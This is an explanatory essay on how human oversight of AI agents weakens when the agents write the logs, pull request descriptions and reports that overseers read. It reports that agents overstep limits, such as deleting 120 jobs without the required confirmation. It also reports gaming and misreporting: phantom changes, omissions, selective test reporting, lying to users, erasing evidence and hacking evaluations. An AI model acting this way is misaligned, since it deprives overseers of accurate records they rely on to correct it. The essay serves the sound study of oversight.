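# Human oversight when AI systems write the documentation and the books

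## What overseers read, and how much of it AI now writes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does, and the overseer is the person assigned to check it. Overseers seldom watch the work as it happens. They learn about it afterwards, or just before they have to make a decision, from records such as logs, reports, ledgers, technical documents and the short notes that programmers attach to their changes.

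This arrangement was never perfect, because people write misleading reports too. But the use of agents is now spreading. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a database or a payment system. An agent can do a piece of work and also write nearly everything that anyone will later read about it. How well people can still supervise that work depends a good deal on the kind of record. A raw log is a record that the surrounding infrastructure captures automatically as events happen, without the agent composing it. A self-report is an AI system's description of its own work in its own words. Many real records mix the two, which is easiest to see by following one job from start to finish.

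### One software change, from task to incident report

Suppose an online shop shows customers in Norway a delivery date that is a day too early. An engineer describes the fault in two sentences to an agent, which searches the program's files for the function that calculates the date, changes eleven lines and runs the program. The software that hosts the agent keeps a full transcript of the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and the results. The commands and results are raw log. The same software captured the reasoning text in the same file, but the agent composed it, so a careful reader treats it as self-report. People who talk about "checking the agent's logs" often mean both.

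The agent then writes tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its output with an expected answer. A build server runs the tests and records that they all passed, and when. This raw log entry may be accurate, but the agent decided what to test and which answers to expect, so an overseer who relies on the entry is relying partly on the agent's judgement.

The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, submitted with a written description so that someone can review it before it is merged into the program. The pull request page contains both raw log and self-report. The raw log includes the list of altered lines, which the version-control system computes by comparing the old files with the new ones, and the account and time of submission, which the hosting service records. The self-report is the description at the top: "Corrects the time zone for Norwegian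 orders. No effect on other countries. All tests pass." The overseer, here a second engineer, reads the description, looks through the altered lines and clicks "approve". The service records her click, but not how carefully she reviewed the change.

After the merge, a deployment system puts the new version on the shop's servers and logs the time (raw log). The agent adds a paragraph to the technical documentation on how the site calculates delivery dates. That paragraph is also self-report, but in a year it will read as a plain statement of how the program works, and a newcomer may have no reason to suspect that the agent that made the change also wrote the description.

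Five weeks later the clocks go back, and orders placed around midnight get no delivery date. The monitoring system's count of failed orders is raw log data. The engineer on duty gives the problem to an agent, which reads the error messages, traces the fault to the same eleven lines and repairs them. It then writes an incident report that covers what went wrong, why, how many customers it affected and what will prevent a repeat. Although this may be a fresh run with no memory of the first one, the same system is reporting on its own mistake.

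AI already does the diagnostic part of that last step on serious faults. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the one debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The case is evidence that AI finds such faults, but it doesn't show who writes them up.

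In the shop example, the two sentences at the start are the only prose a person wrote. Raw logs exist at every stage, but they are long and formatted for machines, so an approver who is short of time will rely on the prose.

Office work produces the same mix of raw log and self-report. When a supplier emails an invoice to an agent, the mail server's record of the message is raw log. The agent books the invoice by choosing an account, such as repairs rather than equipment, and adding a line of explanation. The choice and the explanation are both self-report, but the time and user that the accounting software records automatically are raw log. When the agent pays the invoice, the bank's statement line is raw log, while the agent's note to the finance manager, "matched to purchase order and paid", is self-report.

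### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, by the company's count. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview. Some headlines, including The Decoder's, put the share at over 90%, but that figure is a public estimate by Anthropic's leadership that includes scripts and experimental code. The stricter 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably low, because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed either.

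The amount of code has grown along with the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about 4 times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, as of the company's August Risk Report, Anthropic did not yet believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

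Line count is a poor measure of progress but a better measure of an overseer's work, because she has to read the lines. Claude writes 80% of the lines, and an engineer now merges eight times as many as in 2024, so Claude's part alone is more than six times everything an engineer merged then. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If each fix came with its own description, as is usual, somebody had over 800 self-reports to read. Anthropic now counts human code review among its bottlenecks, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge.

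The available figure for Google is lower and less clearly defined. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) cites a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code there. The share may have changed since. The figure is also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because "new code" may include lines that were never merged to production, and "AI-generated" could include short suggestions that an engineer accepts while typing, not only finished changes that an agent submits with its own description. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools.

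AI's share of code looks much smaller outside the laboratories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code at 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, or 2.6 million a week. (A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message attached.) AI's total share must be higher, since Claude Code is one of several such tools, and it is rising. Anthropic reports, in a study of how people use Claude Code, that the proportion of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Still, Anthropic is one of the most AI-heavy workplaces in the world, so its 80% figure is not typical of the software industry.

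### The work that Claude "leads"

The share of code that AI writes does not show who decided what the code should do. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which attempts to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", which Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains as doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task end to end from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works fully autonomously.

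By Anthropic's figures, Claude was at the "leads" level (AL4) for under 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and for 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no measured area at AL5. The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for oversight. Someone who gives a high-level prompt and supervises learns what happened largely from what Claude returns, so she needs the written account more than someone who directs closely and sees much of the work as it happens.

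The 26% figure is uncertain because Claude rated its own share of the work, using documents that it had quite possibly helped write. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. In the original publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic concedes both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. These problems do not make the figure wrong, and the rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that modest rating errors would not erase it, provided that the rating method stayed the same throughout. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell from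 the figure how large the errors are.

According to the same publication, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one to two per thousand, which would mean roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Through this central monitoring, people see about one in every one to two million transcripts, which are the fullest record of what agents do. The 50 are the cases the system ranks highest, and engineers presumably also look at transcripts of agents they run themselves, so this ratio is not an estimate of how much people read in total.

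Outsiders have had one substantial chance to check this account, when Anthropic let the Berkeley nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) review internal data and interview staff. METR found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations,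 with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and for now that description still fits fairly well.

### From code to documents

The figures so far measure code or research work, so they don't establish that AI systems write most of the documentation.

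Some evidence comes close to measuring how much documentation AI writes. In a survey of organisations that Anthropic published, 59% said that agents free up time on documentation, the same share as for writing code, and 60% named data analysis and report generation among the highest-impact uses outside engineering. A firm could give those answers whether agents drafted a tenth of its reports or all of them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells agents. Anthropic (2026) has also added a classifier to its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, that labels what each conversation produced. This can show what share of Claude's output consists of documents, but an overseer would want to know what share of an organisation's documents came from an AI system. Commits are perhaps the best clue. An agent that makes a commit normally writes the commit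 message too, so the share of commit messages that AI writes should roughly match its share of commits.

The claim that AI writes most documentation is therefore an extrapolation from code, though it seems reasonable for a laboratory like Anthropic. An agent that has just finished a change can describe it with little extra work, and an engineer who no longer writes the code has little reason to write the description. The extrapolation is weakest for documents that a named person is liable for, such as a report to a regulator or a signed set of accounts, which people may still write or at least rewrite. There are few of these compared with the millions of commit messages, but outside overseers depend on them heavily. AI could therefore write nine tenths of an organisation's documentation by word count and still have drafted little of what its regulator reads.

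Ordinary accounting software has posted many ledger entries by fixed rules for decades, so a high share of machine-made entries would be neither new nor especially worrying. The important figure is the share of entries that rest on an agent's own judgement about what a payment was for, which can't be inferred from AI's share of merged code.

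## The difference between nominal and substantive oversight

The engineer who approved the change to the Norwegian delivery dates followed her company's process, but the fault still went live. One missed fault proves little, because careful reviewers miss things too. Better evidence would be whether she was more likely to object to a faulty change than to a sound one.

Oversight is nominal when people carry out its formal steps but those steps would not change the outcome if something were wrong. It is substantive when it appreciably raises the chance that someone notices a bad action and stops or corrects it. Both definitions depend on what would happen if something went wrong, so neither the overseer's diligence nor the number of forms she has signed can establish which kind of oversight is in place. An operator can have nominal oversight without knowing it, even if no one has skipped a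 step.

Paper evidence of oversight is easy to produce. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that must document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can identify the overseer but can't show whether she ever sees anything that would give her a reason to object.

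### What an overseer needs

Researchers and legislators write more often of "effective" or "meaningful" oversight than of "substantive" oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and work out their meaning from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly to reduce risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

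Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither is a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. A costly option can still be real. An overseer who can halt a whole production line has causal power, even though halting it on a whim would be foolish.

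Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". An overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. Her knowledge can have gaps, as long as she knows enough to recognize a risk and what would reduce it.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

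An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. A recruiter who must invite only the strongest-looking candidates and also guard against unfair rankings has conflicting duties. Making overseers accountable can help or hurt. For example, someone who has to file a report after every override may let through an output that she doubts but can't easily explain rejecting.

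On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An overseer who had no way to know about a fault was therefore not responsible for letting it through, whatever her job title. People in a similar position seem to feel this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link to a drone crash. This result supports the account only indirectly, because it concerns how people perceive their role.

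Of these conditions, records mostly affect epistemic access. Even if an operator gives the overseer authority, a working stop button, reasonable hours and every reason to care, she will fail if she can't find out what the agent did.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions (the two papers share authors) but judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available to her, she detects it, and she interprets it correctly. To intervene, she needs capability, which covers authority, skill and willingness. She also needs a feasible action, meaning one that is available in the situation and addresses the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. Fitting intentions thus become part of capability. Self-control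 is not a separate category, though lapses of attention are listed among the things that impair detection.

For the study of records, the newer framework's main advantage is that it splits epistemic access into parts. Information can be missing from the record, or the reader can overlook it. Training and better screens help readers notice what is recorded, but they can't supply missing information.

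Conversely, an overseer can have all the information but too little time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. That leaves under 15 seconds per answer. The experts had the sample solution and the students' answers on paper, so they did not depend on the system's account of its own work. They often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The analysis covers the experts' experiences and needs, not how many errors they caught, so it is evidence about what such work is like but only suggestive about how many errors get through.

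Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight happens at several levels. A radiologist may correct one AI-generated report, a developer may look for a gradual decline across thousands of them, and a compliance officer may order retraining in response to patient reports. The developer and the compliance officer never see most individual cases, so they probably depend on records even more than the radiologist does.

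### Green's objection to oversight rules

A law that requires oversight may do little good if people often lack what effective oversight needs. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such a law can also do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All rest on the assumption that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes.

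Most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. They defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several US jurisdictions override risk-scoring tools, they frequently do so to detain defendants the tools recommended releasing. Many policies recommend explaining the algorithm's output to officials, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong outputs more.

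Requiring human oversight that doesn't work has two bad effects. It lets an agency adopt a system that the public would not accept without a safeguard, and it shifts blame to whoever was closest to the machine. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation.

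Green finds the same pattern in a 2016 ruling of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

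He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the people overseeing it can do what the rule expects of them.

Green notes some evidence that oversight can work. In one study, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite that study among their reasons for not dismissing oversight outright. Green's cases differ from the oversight of agents, because they mostly involve an algorithm that scores one person, about whom the official has other information. Overseeing an agent may be harder because the agent wrote much of the file, but it may also be easier because the overseer can rerun a program, while a judge can't test a prediction about a defendant that way. Despite these differences, the point about legitimacy applies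 wherever people accept a system because someone oversees it, even though that person can't correct it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is perhaps the most prominent rule of this kind. It covers only "high-risk" systems. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the start dates for the main groups of these systems are December 2027 and August 2028. The article would most likely not cover an agent that edits an online shop's code.

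The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
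- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on automated output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities may be exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. The organisation that uses a high-risk system must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

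Sterz and colleagues, who worked from a near-final version of the Act, find most of their conditions in the list in Article 14(4). The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements to understand and interpret correspond to epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also note that the list never mentions the system's inputs, although an overseer may need to see them to judge the outputs.

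The five points leave a further gap when AI writes the records. They cover what the overseer can understand and do, but they don't require any of her information to come from outside the system, though separate articles of the Act deal with automatic logs. A provider could give an overseer clear screens, good training material and a working stop button when her only source of information is the system's own false account. It is hard to say whether that would break the law. The general requirement is that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and Sterz and colleagues expect that the courts will have to settle what that word means.

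### A test, and what it shows about records

A practical test asks whether an overseer is more likely to intervene when an action was bad than when it was fine. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(intervention | bad action) > P(intervention | fine action)

If the two probabilities are equal, the overseer's decisions carry no information about the actions, and the operator could replace her with a coin toss. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything, for whom both probabilities are 0, and of one who rejects everything, for whom both are 1. The second reviewer stops every bad action without noticing any of them, and the operator could get the same result by switching the system off. The wider the gap between the probabilities, the more substantive the oversight. No particular gap marks the boundary between nominal and substantive oversight, which fits the view of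 Sterz and colleagues that effectiveness comes in degrees and that how much is enough depends on the context.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. The record contains enough to reveal 30% of the bad ones, which is 6. A reviewer who works only from the record catches 90% of what it reveals, so on average she catches 5.4 of the 20:

bad actions caught = 20 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 5.4

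A perfect reviewer in her place, who overlooks nothing, would catch 6 of the 20 bad actions. If the operator instead keeps the original reviewer and improves the record so that it reveals 60% of the bad actions, she would catch 20 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 10.8. A reviewer who reads only the record can't catch bad actions it doesn't reveal, however skilled or diligent she is, and the original record fails to reveal 14 of the 20.

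Records don't always matter more than readers. The number of bad actions caught depends on the share the record reveals multiplied by the share of those the reviewer catches, so doubling either share doubles the result. If a reviewer caught only 10% of what the record revealed, her catch rate would be the obvious thing to fix. Improving one share can also lower the other. If the improved record is so long that her catch rate falls from 90% to 45%, she is back to catching 5.4. The example also counts all bad actions equally, but a single disastrous one among the 14 could outweigh everything she caught.

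The example also shows why the number of objections is a poor measure of oversight. Green criticises guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful human involvement, because people often override the wrong outputs. If the reviewer also mistakenly objects to 2% of the 980 fine actions, she makes about 25 objections, of which 5.4 are correct. A colleague who objects to every fortieth action without reading anything also makes 25, but catches only 0.5 bad actions on average. A manager who counts overrides would rate them equally. The test distinguishes them because the reviewer intervenes in 27% of bad actions and 2% of fine ones, while her colleague intervenes in 2.5% of both.

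### Three hard cases

A reviewer who has never objected because nothing has ever been wrong may still provide entirely substantive oversight, since the test is what she would do with a bad action. If 2% of actions were bad and she caught 27% of those, the chance of her catching nothing in 1,000 actions would be less than 1 in 200. A long run without objections is therefore some evidence, but it could mean either that almost nothing was wrong or that she catches almost nothing. To find out which, someone would have to slip known faults into her queue or investigate a sample of what she approved.

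A careful reviewer with a false record is in a worse position. Suppose the agent's description, tests and documentation of a code change all agree but are wrong. She spends an hour on them and approves the change, just as she would have approved a sound change with the same paperwork. Her oversight is therefore nominal, although nobody could fault her work. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she lacked epistemic access and was not responsible for the failure. In practice she would usually also have the list of altered lines, which the agent can't misreport, and which helps her to the extent that she can spot the fault in the code itself.

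Careful reading of self-reports can even reverse the result of the test, so that a reviewer intervenes more often when the action was fine than when it was faulty. A conscientious reviewer may well object to a sound change because the agent wrote "I could not check this for leap years", and may let a broken change through because another agent described it with complete confidence.

In the last case, the overseer has causal power without epistemic access. She has a working stop button but no idea what the system is doing. Either she never presses the button or she presses it for reasons unrelated to the system's conduct, and both fail the test. The button is still of some use if she can learn of harm from another source. In the shop, even an ignorant overseer would eventually have had reason to switch off the new version after seeing a count of failed orders. That would have limited the damage,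 but only after some customers had placed orders without a delivery date.

The test leaves out deterrence. An engineer who expects a colleague to review an agent's work may give the agent better instructions, even if the colleague never catches anything. This benefit depends on the engineer believing the review works, so it may not last if the review is nominal.

### The argument in four premises

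The claim that people lose substantive oversight when AI systems write the records rests on four premises:

1. Overseers learn what systems did mainly from records.
2. Records that systems write about themselves are sometimes wrong or incomplete where it matters.
3. People cannot check enough of these records against independent evidence, meaning evidence that the system did not write and could not alter.
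4. AI readers do not make up the shortfall.

The conclusion is that oversight becomes nominal even though everyone follows every formal step.

The argument depends on how much the records hide, though its wording obscures this a little. Records that are "sometimes" wrong weaken oversight but don't make it nominal. The reviewer who catches 5.4 bad actions out of 20 does a mediocre job, but her oversight is not nominal. Oversight becomes nominal only if the records conceal most of the bad actions that matter and checks by people and machines uncover few of them.

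The claim that overseers depend on records seems almost trivially true if records include raw logs. For the argument to work, overseers must depend on self-reports, because the second premise concerns only what systems write about themselves. Observations of what reviewers open and read before they approve something would support this claim. It would fail where overseers mostly use raw logs or see results for themselves, like a warehouse manager who counts the boxes.

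A few false self-reports would show that such reports are sometimes wrong, but not how much this matters. To find that out, researchers would have to compare agents' descriptions with raw logs or repeated runs, and report the results for bad actions separately. In the example, a record that was accurate about all 980 fine actions and false about all 20 bad ones would be 98% accurate but would reveal none of the problems. The premise would be weakened if agents disclosed their serious faults about as reliably as a competent observer would, or if their errors were mainly about trivial matters.

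Whether people can check enough depends on what counts as enough. Timed reviews with planted faults would measure how much a person can verify in an hour, and operators could compare that with the number of records they produce. Random checks stop few bad actions. If 20 of 1,000 actions are bad, someone who thoroughly investigates 50 chosen at random will find one on average. But if the checks continue for long enough, they give the operator an estimate of how often the records are wrong. People would be most likely to check enough where an operator can tell in advance which few actions could do serious harm and have people verify all of them, provided that those people keep the skill to judge work they no longer do.

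An AI reader that sees only the self-report has the same upper limit as a person, 6 out of 20 in the example. One that can also search the raw logs might do much better. Testing this would mean measuring how many known bad actions it catches, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it tends to miss the same faults as the system that wrote the record. A high catch rate, with misses unrelated to that system's, would show that the premise is wrong. But the AI reader's findings are themselves an AI-written record, so an overseer who relies on them needs some independent reason to believe them.

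## How accurate AI systems are when they describe their own work

AI systems make mistakes when they describe their own work, as people do. The second premise also requires that those mistakes hide faults in the work. Nearly all the measurements come from software, where researchers can compare the description with the code. Ledgers raise separate problems because they can balance and still be wrong.

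### Four faults in a record

In the earlier example of the shop's pull request, the agent writes "No effect on other countries" because it never found the place where the program also uses the function for orders to Sweden. This is an error, in that the statement is false but nothing the agent had read contradicted it.

Suppose the agent also switched off a slow postcode check to get its tests running, and the description doesn't mention this. That is an omission, even if every sentence in the description is true.

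Reporting only the most flattering results is closely related to omission. For example, an agent might run the tests six times, with only the last run passing, and write "All tests passed on the final run." A reader who isn't told about the five failures will conclude that the change is reliable.

A falsehood is deliberate, as the term is used here, if the agent already had information contradicting its statement when it wrote it. This definition doesn't require a theory of what AI systems want. An example would be an agent writing "Checked against last year's orders" when it ran no such check and its reasoning text shows that it decided to skip it.

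| Fault | What a reader can notice in the text alone | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A contradiction within the text, or with something she already knows | The code, or a repeat of the test |
| Omission | The absence of something she knew to expect, such as test results | The full list of altered lines and commands |
| Flattering selection | Odd or partial wording, such as "on the final run" | The results of every run |
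| Deliberate falsehood | The same signs as for an error, and no sign of intent | The transcript, read against the statement |

A reader who has only the text will therefore miss most of these faults. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice, because she has no reason to expect the missing material. Errors and deliberate falsehoods look the same on the page, but they affect oversight differently. Errors can turn up anywhere, whereas a system that writes falsehoods to make its work look finished will do so mainly when the work has gone badly.

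Developers draw similar distinctions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives separate scores for false claims that a task is complete or verified, important omissions, failure to disclose "bad or lazy behavior", and intentional deception. Flattering selection has no separate score and would presumably count as omission.

The same card contains an example of omission. A user had asked Claude to clean up a batch of jobs, and a later system message required fresh confirmation before any deletion. Claude quoted this rule in its reasoning text, decided that the earlier request counted as confirmation, and deleted all 120 jobs without raising the matter with the user. A closing message of "120 jobs deleted" would have been true, but it would have left out that Claude never got fresh confirmation.

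### Pull request descriptions checked against the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to fairly popular public projects on GitHub. They define inconsistency as the degree to which a pull request's title and description diverge from the code changes underneath. Reading them all by hand was impractical, so they built a similarity score between 0 and 1:

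similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions. For instance, an agent that claims to have added tests should have changed a test file. The task-type part compares the description's wording with the pull request's label, such as "bug fix".

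To calibrate the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then counted a pull request as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61, the cut-off that best reproduced their labels.

By this measure 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. The score is crude, though. About a quarter of the pull requests it flagged in the hand-labelled set were not misaligned, and it caught only 55% of those that were. Correcting the count for both kinds of mistake gives about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%:

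406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 550

This correction is rough, because the researchers spread their sample across score levels instead of drawing it at random. A bigger limitation is that the score can't be used to check most claims. The shop agent's description mentions a date fix and passing tests, and the agent did change date code and write tests, so the description would probably score well despite its false claim about other countries. The 1.7% is best understood as the share of glaring mismatches, excluding partially aligned cases.

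Researchers find more errors when they look for unsupported statements of any kind. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) cites earlier work that found hallucinations in about 20% of AI-generated commit messages and 50% of AI-generated code reviews.

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partially or wholly misaligned pull requests by hand, using eight categories that an AI model had drafted and two people had refined. The most common type, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the description claims a change that the code doesn't contain. In 22.0% the description understated the scope of the change by leaving things out, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or incomplete. Comparing the description with the code can't show whether a phantom change was an error or a deliberate falsehood.

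Many of the phantom changes may be fairly harmless. GitHub Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and phantom changes made up 74% of its misaligned cases. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of these descriptions were plans for work the agent never carried out, a mismatch reviewers can spot in seconds.

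Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests flagged for highly inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the rest. Copilot also affects this result. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of its flagged pull requests, so the overall gap is weaker evidence of substantive oversight than it appears. For the other four agents together, the published counts give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and roughly 82% for the rest. A statistical model that allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change also found lower acceptance for flagged pull requests. It can't show that the description was the reason, since muddled work may get both a poor description and a rejection.

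The highly inconsistent pull requests that maintainers merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. Flagged pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments on average than the rest, so much of the extra time may have been spent waiting rather than on closer scrutiny.

### How people's descriptions compare

Gong and colleagues did not compare agents with human programmers, so their figures can't show whether agents describe their changes worse than programmers do. Two other studies that use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, include people.

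*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. Ogenrwot and Businge used language models to convert each description and the matching code changes into lists of numbers, then measured how close the two lists were. Agents' descriptions were slightly closer to the code on average, scoring 0.936 against 0.929 for people's with one language model and 0.825 against 0.782 with another. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions are "generally coherent" with their edits. Restricting the study to merged work makes agents, and presumably people too, look somewhat better than they are, because maintainers had already rejected many of the worst mismatches.

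Pham and Ghaleb found that agents did better than people on single commits, with a median similarity between message and code of 0.72 against 0.68. An AI grader also preferred the agents' commit messages by a small absolute margin, giving them a median of 4 out of 10 against 2 for the human ones. People did better on whole pull requests, at 0.88 against 0.86. Pham and Ghaleb interpret this as a sign that agents are weaker at combining several changes into one account.

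That last figure needs careful interpretation because it is based on comparing the description with the commit messages, not with the code. In an agent's pull request, the agent usually writes both, so an agent that made the same false claim in both places would get a high score.

Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to truth. "All tests pass" and "two tests fail" share a subject and much of their wording, so a similarity measure may place them close together. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness. The two studies establish that agents write about the right thing roughly as well as programmers do, but an overseer cannot learn from either study how often an agent reports that something is broken.

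The agents are also old for the field. Their pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before any of the models in the 2026 system cards were released. Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596 agent pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb started with, so it can hardly have affected their results.

### What happens when the task is hard

Hard tasks are a better test of whether an agent describes its work accurately, because the agent may be unable to finish and still has to write something at the end. An agent that has finished an easy task has few failures to leave out.

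METR studied how accurately AI systems describe their own work in its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. METR's examples of deception include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood, and erasing evidence. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way.

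"Routinely" should not be read as a rate, because METR drew its incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own tests, which are not a random sample of what agents do. METR also knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents in the incidents it collected mostly seem to have been trying to get a task done, or to get it accepted as done, which is still a serious problem for an overseer who depends on their reports.

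The report's findings on what agents can do make their dishonesty a more serious problem. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker when the work called for strategic judgement. An operator can often test the kind of work that agents do well and hardly needs their account of it, but has to rely on that account more when results are hard to test, which is also where the work is worse.

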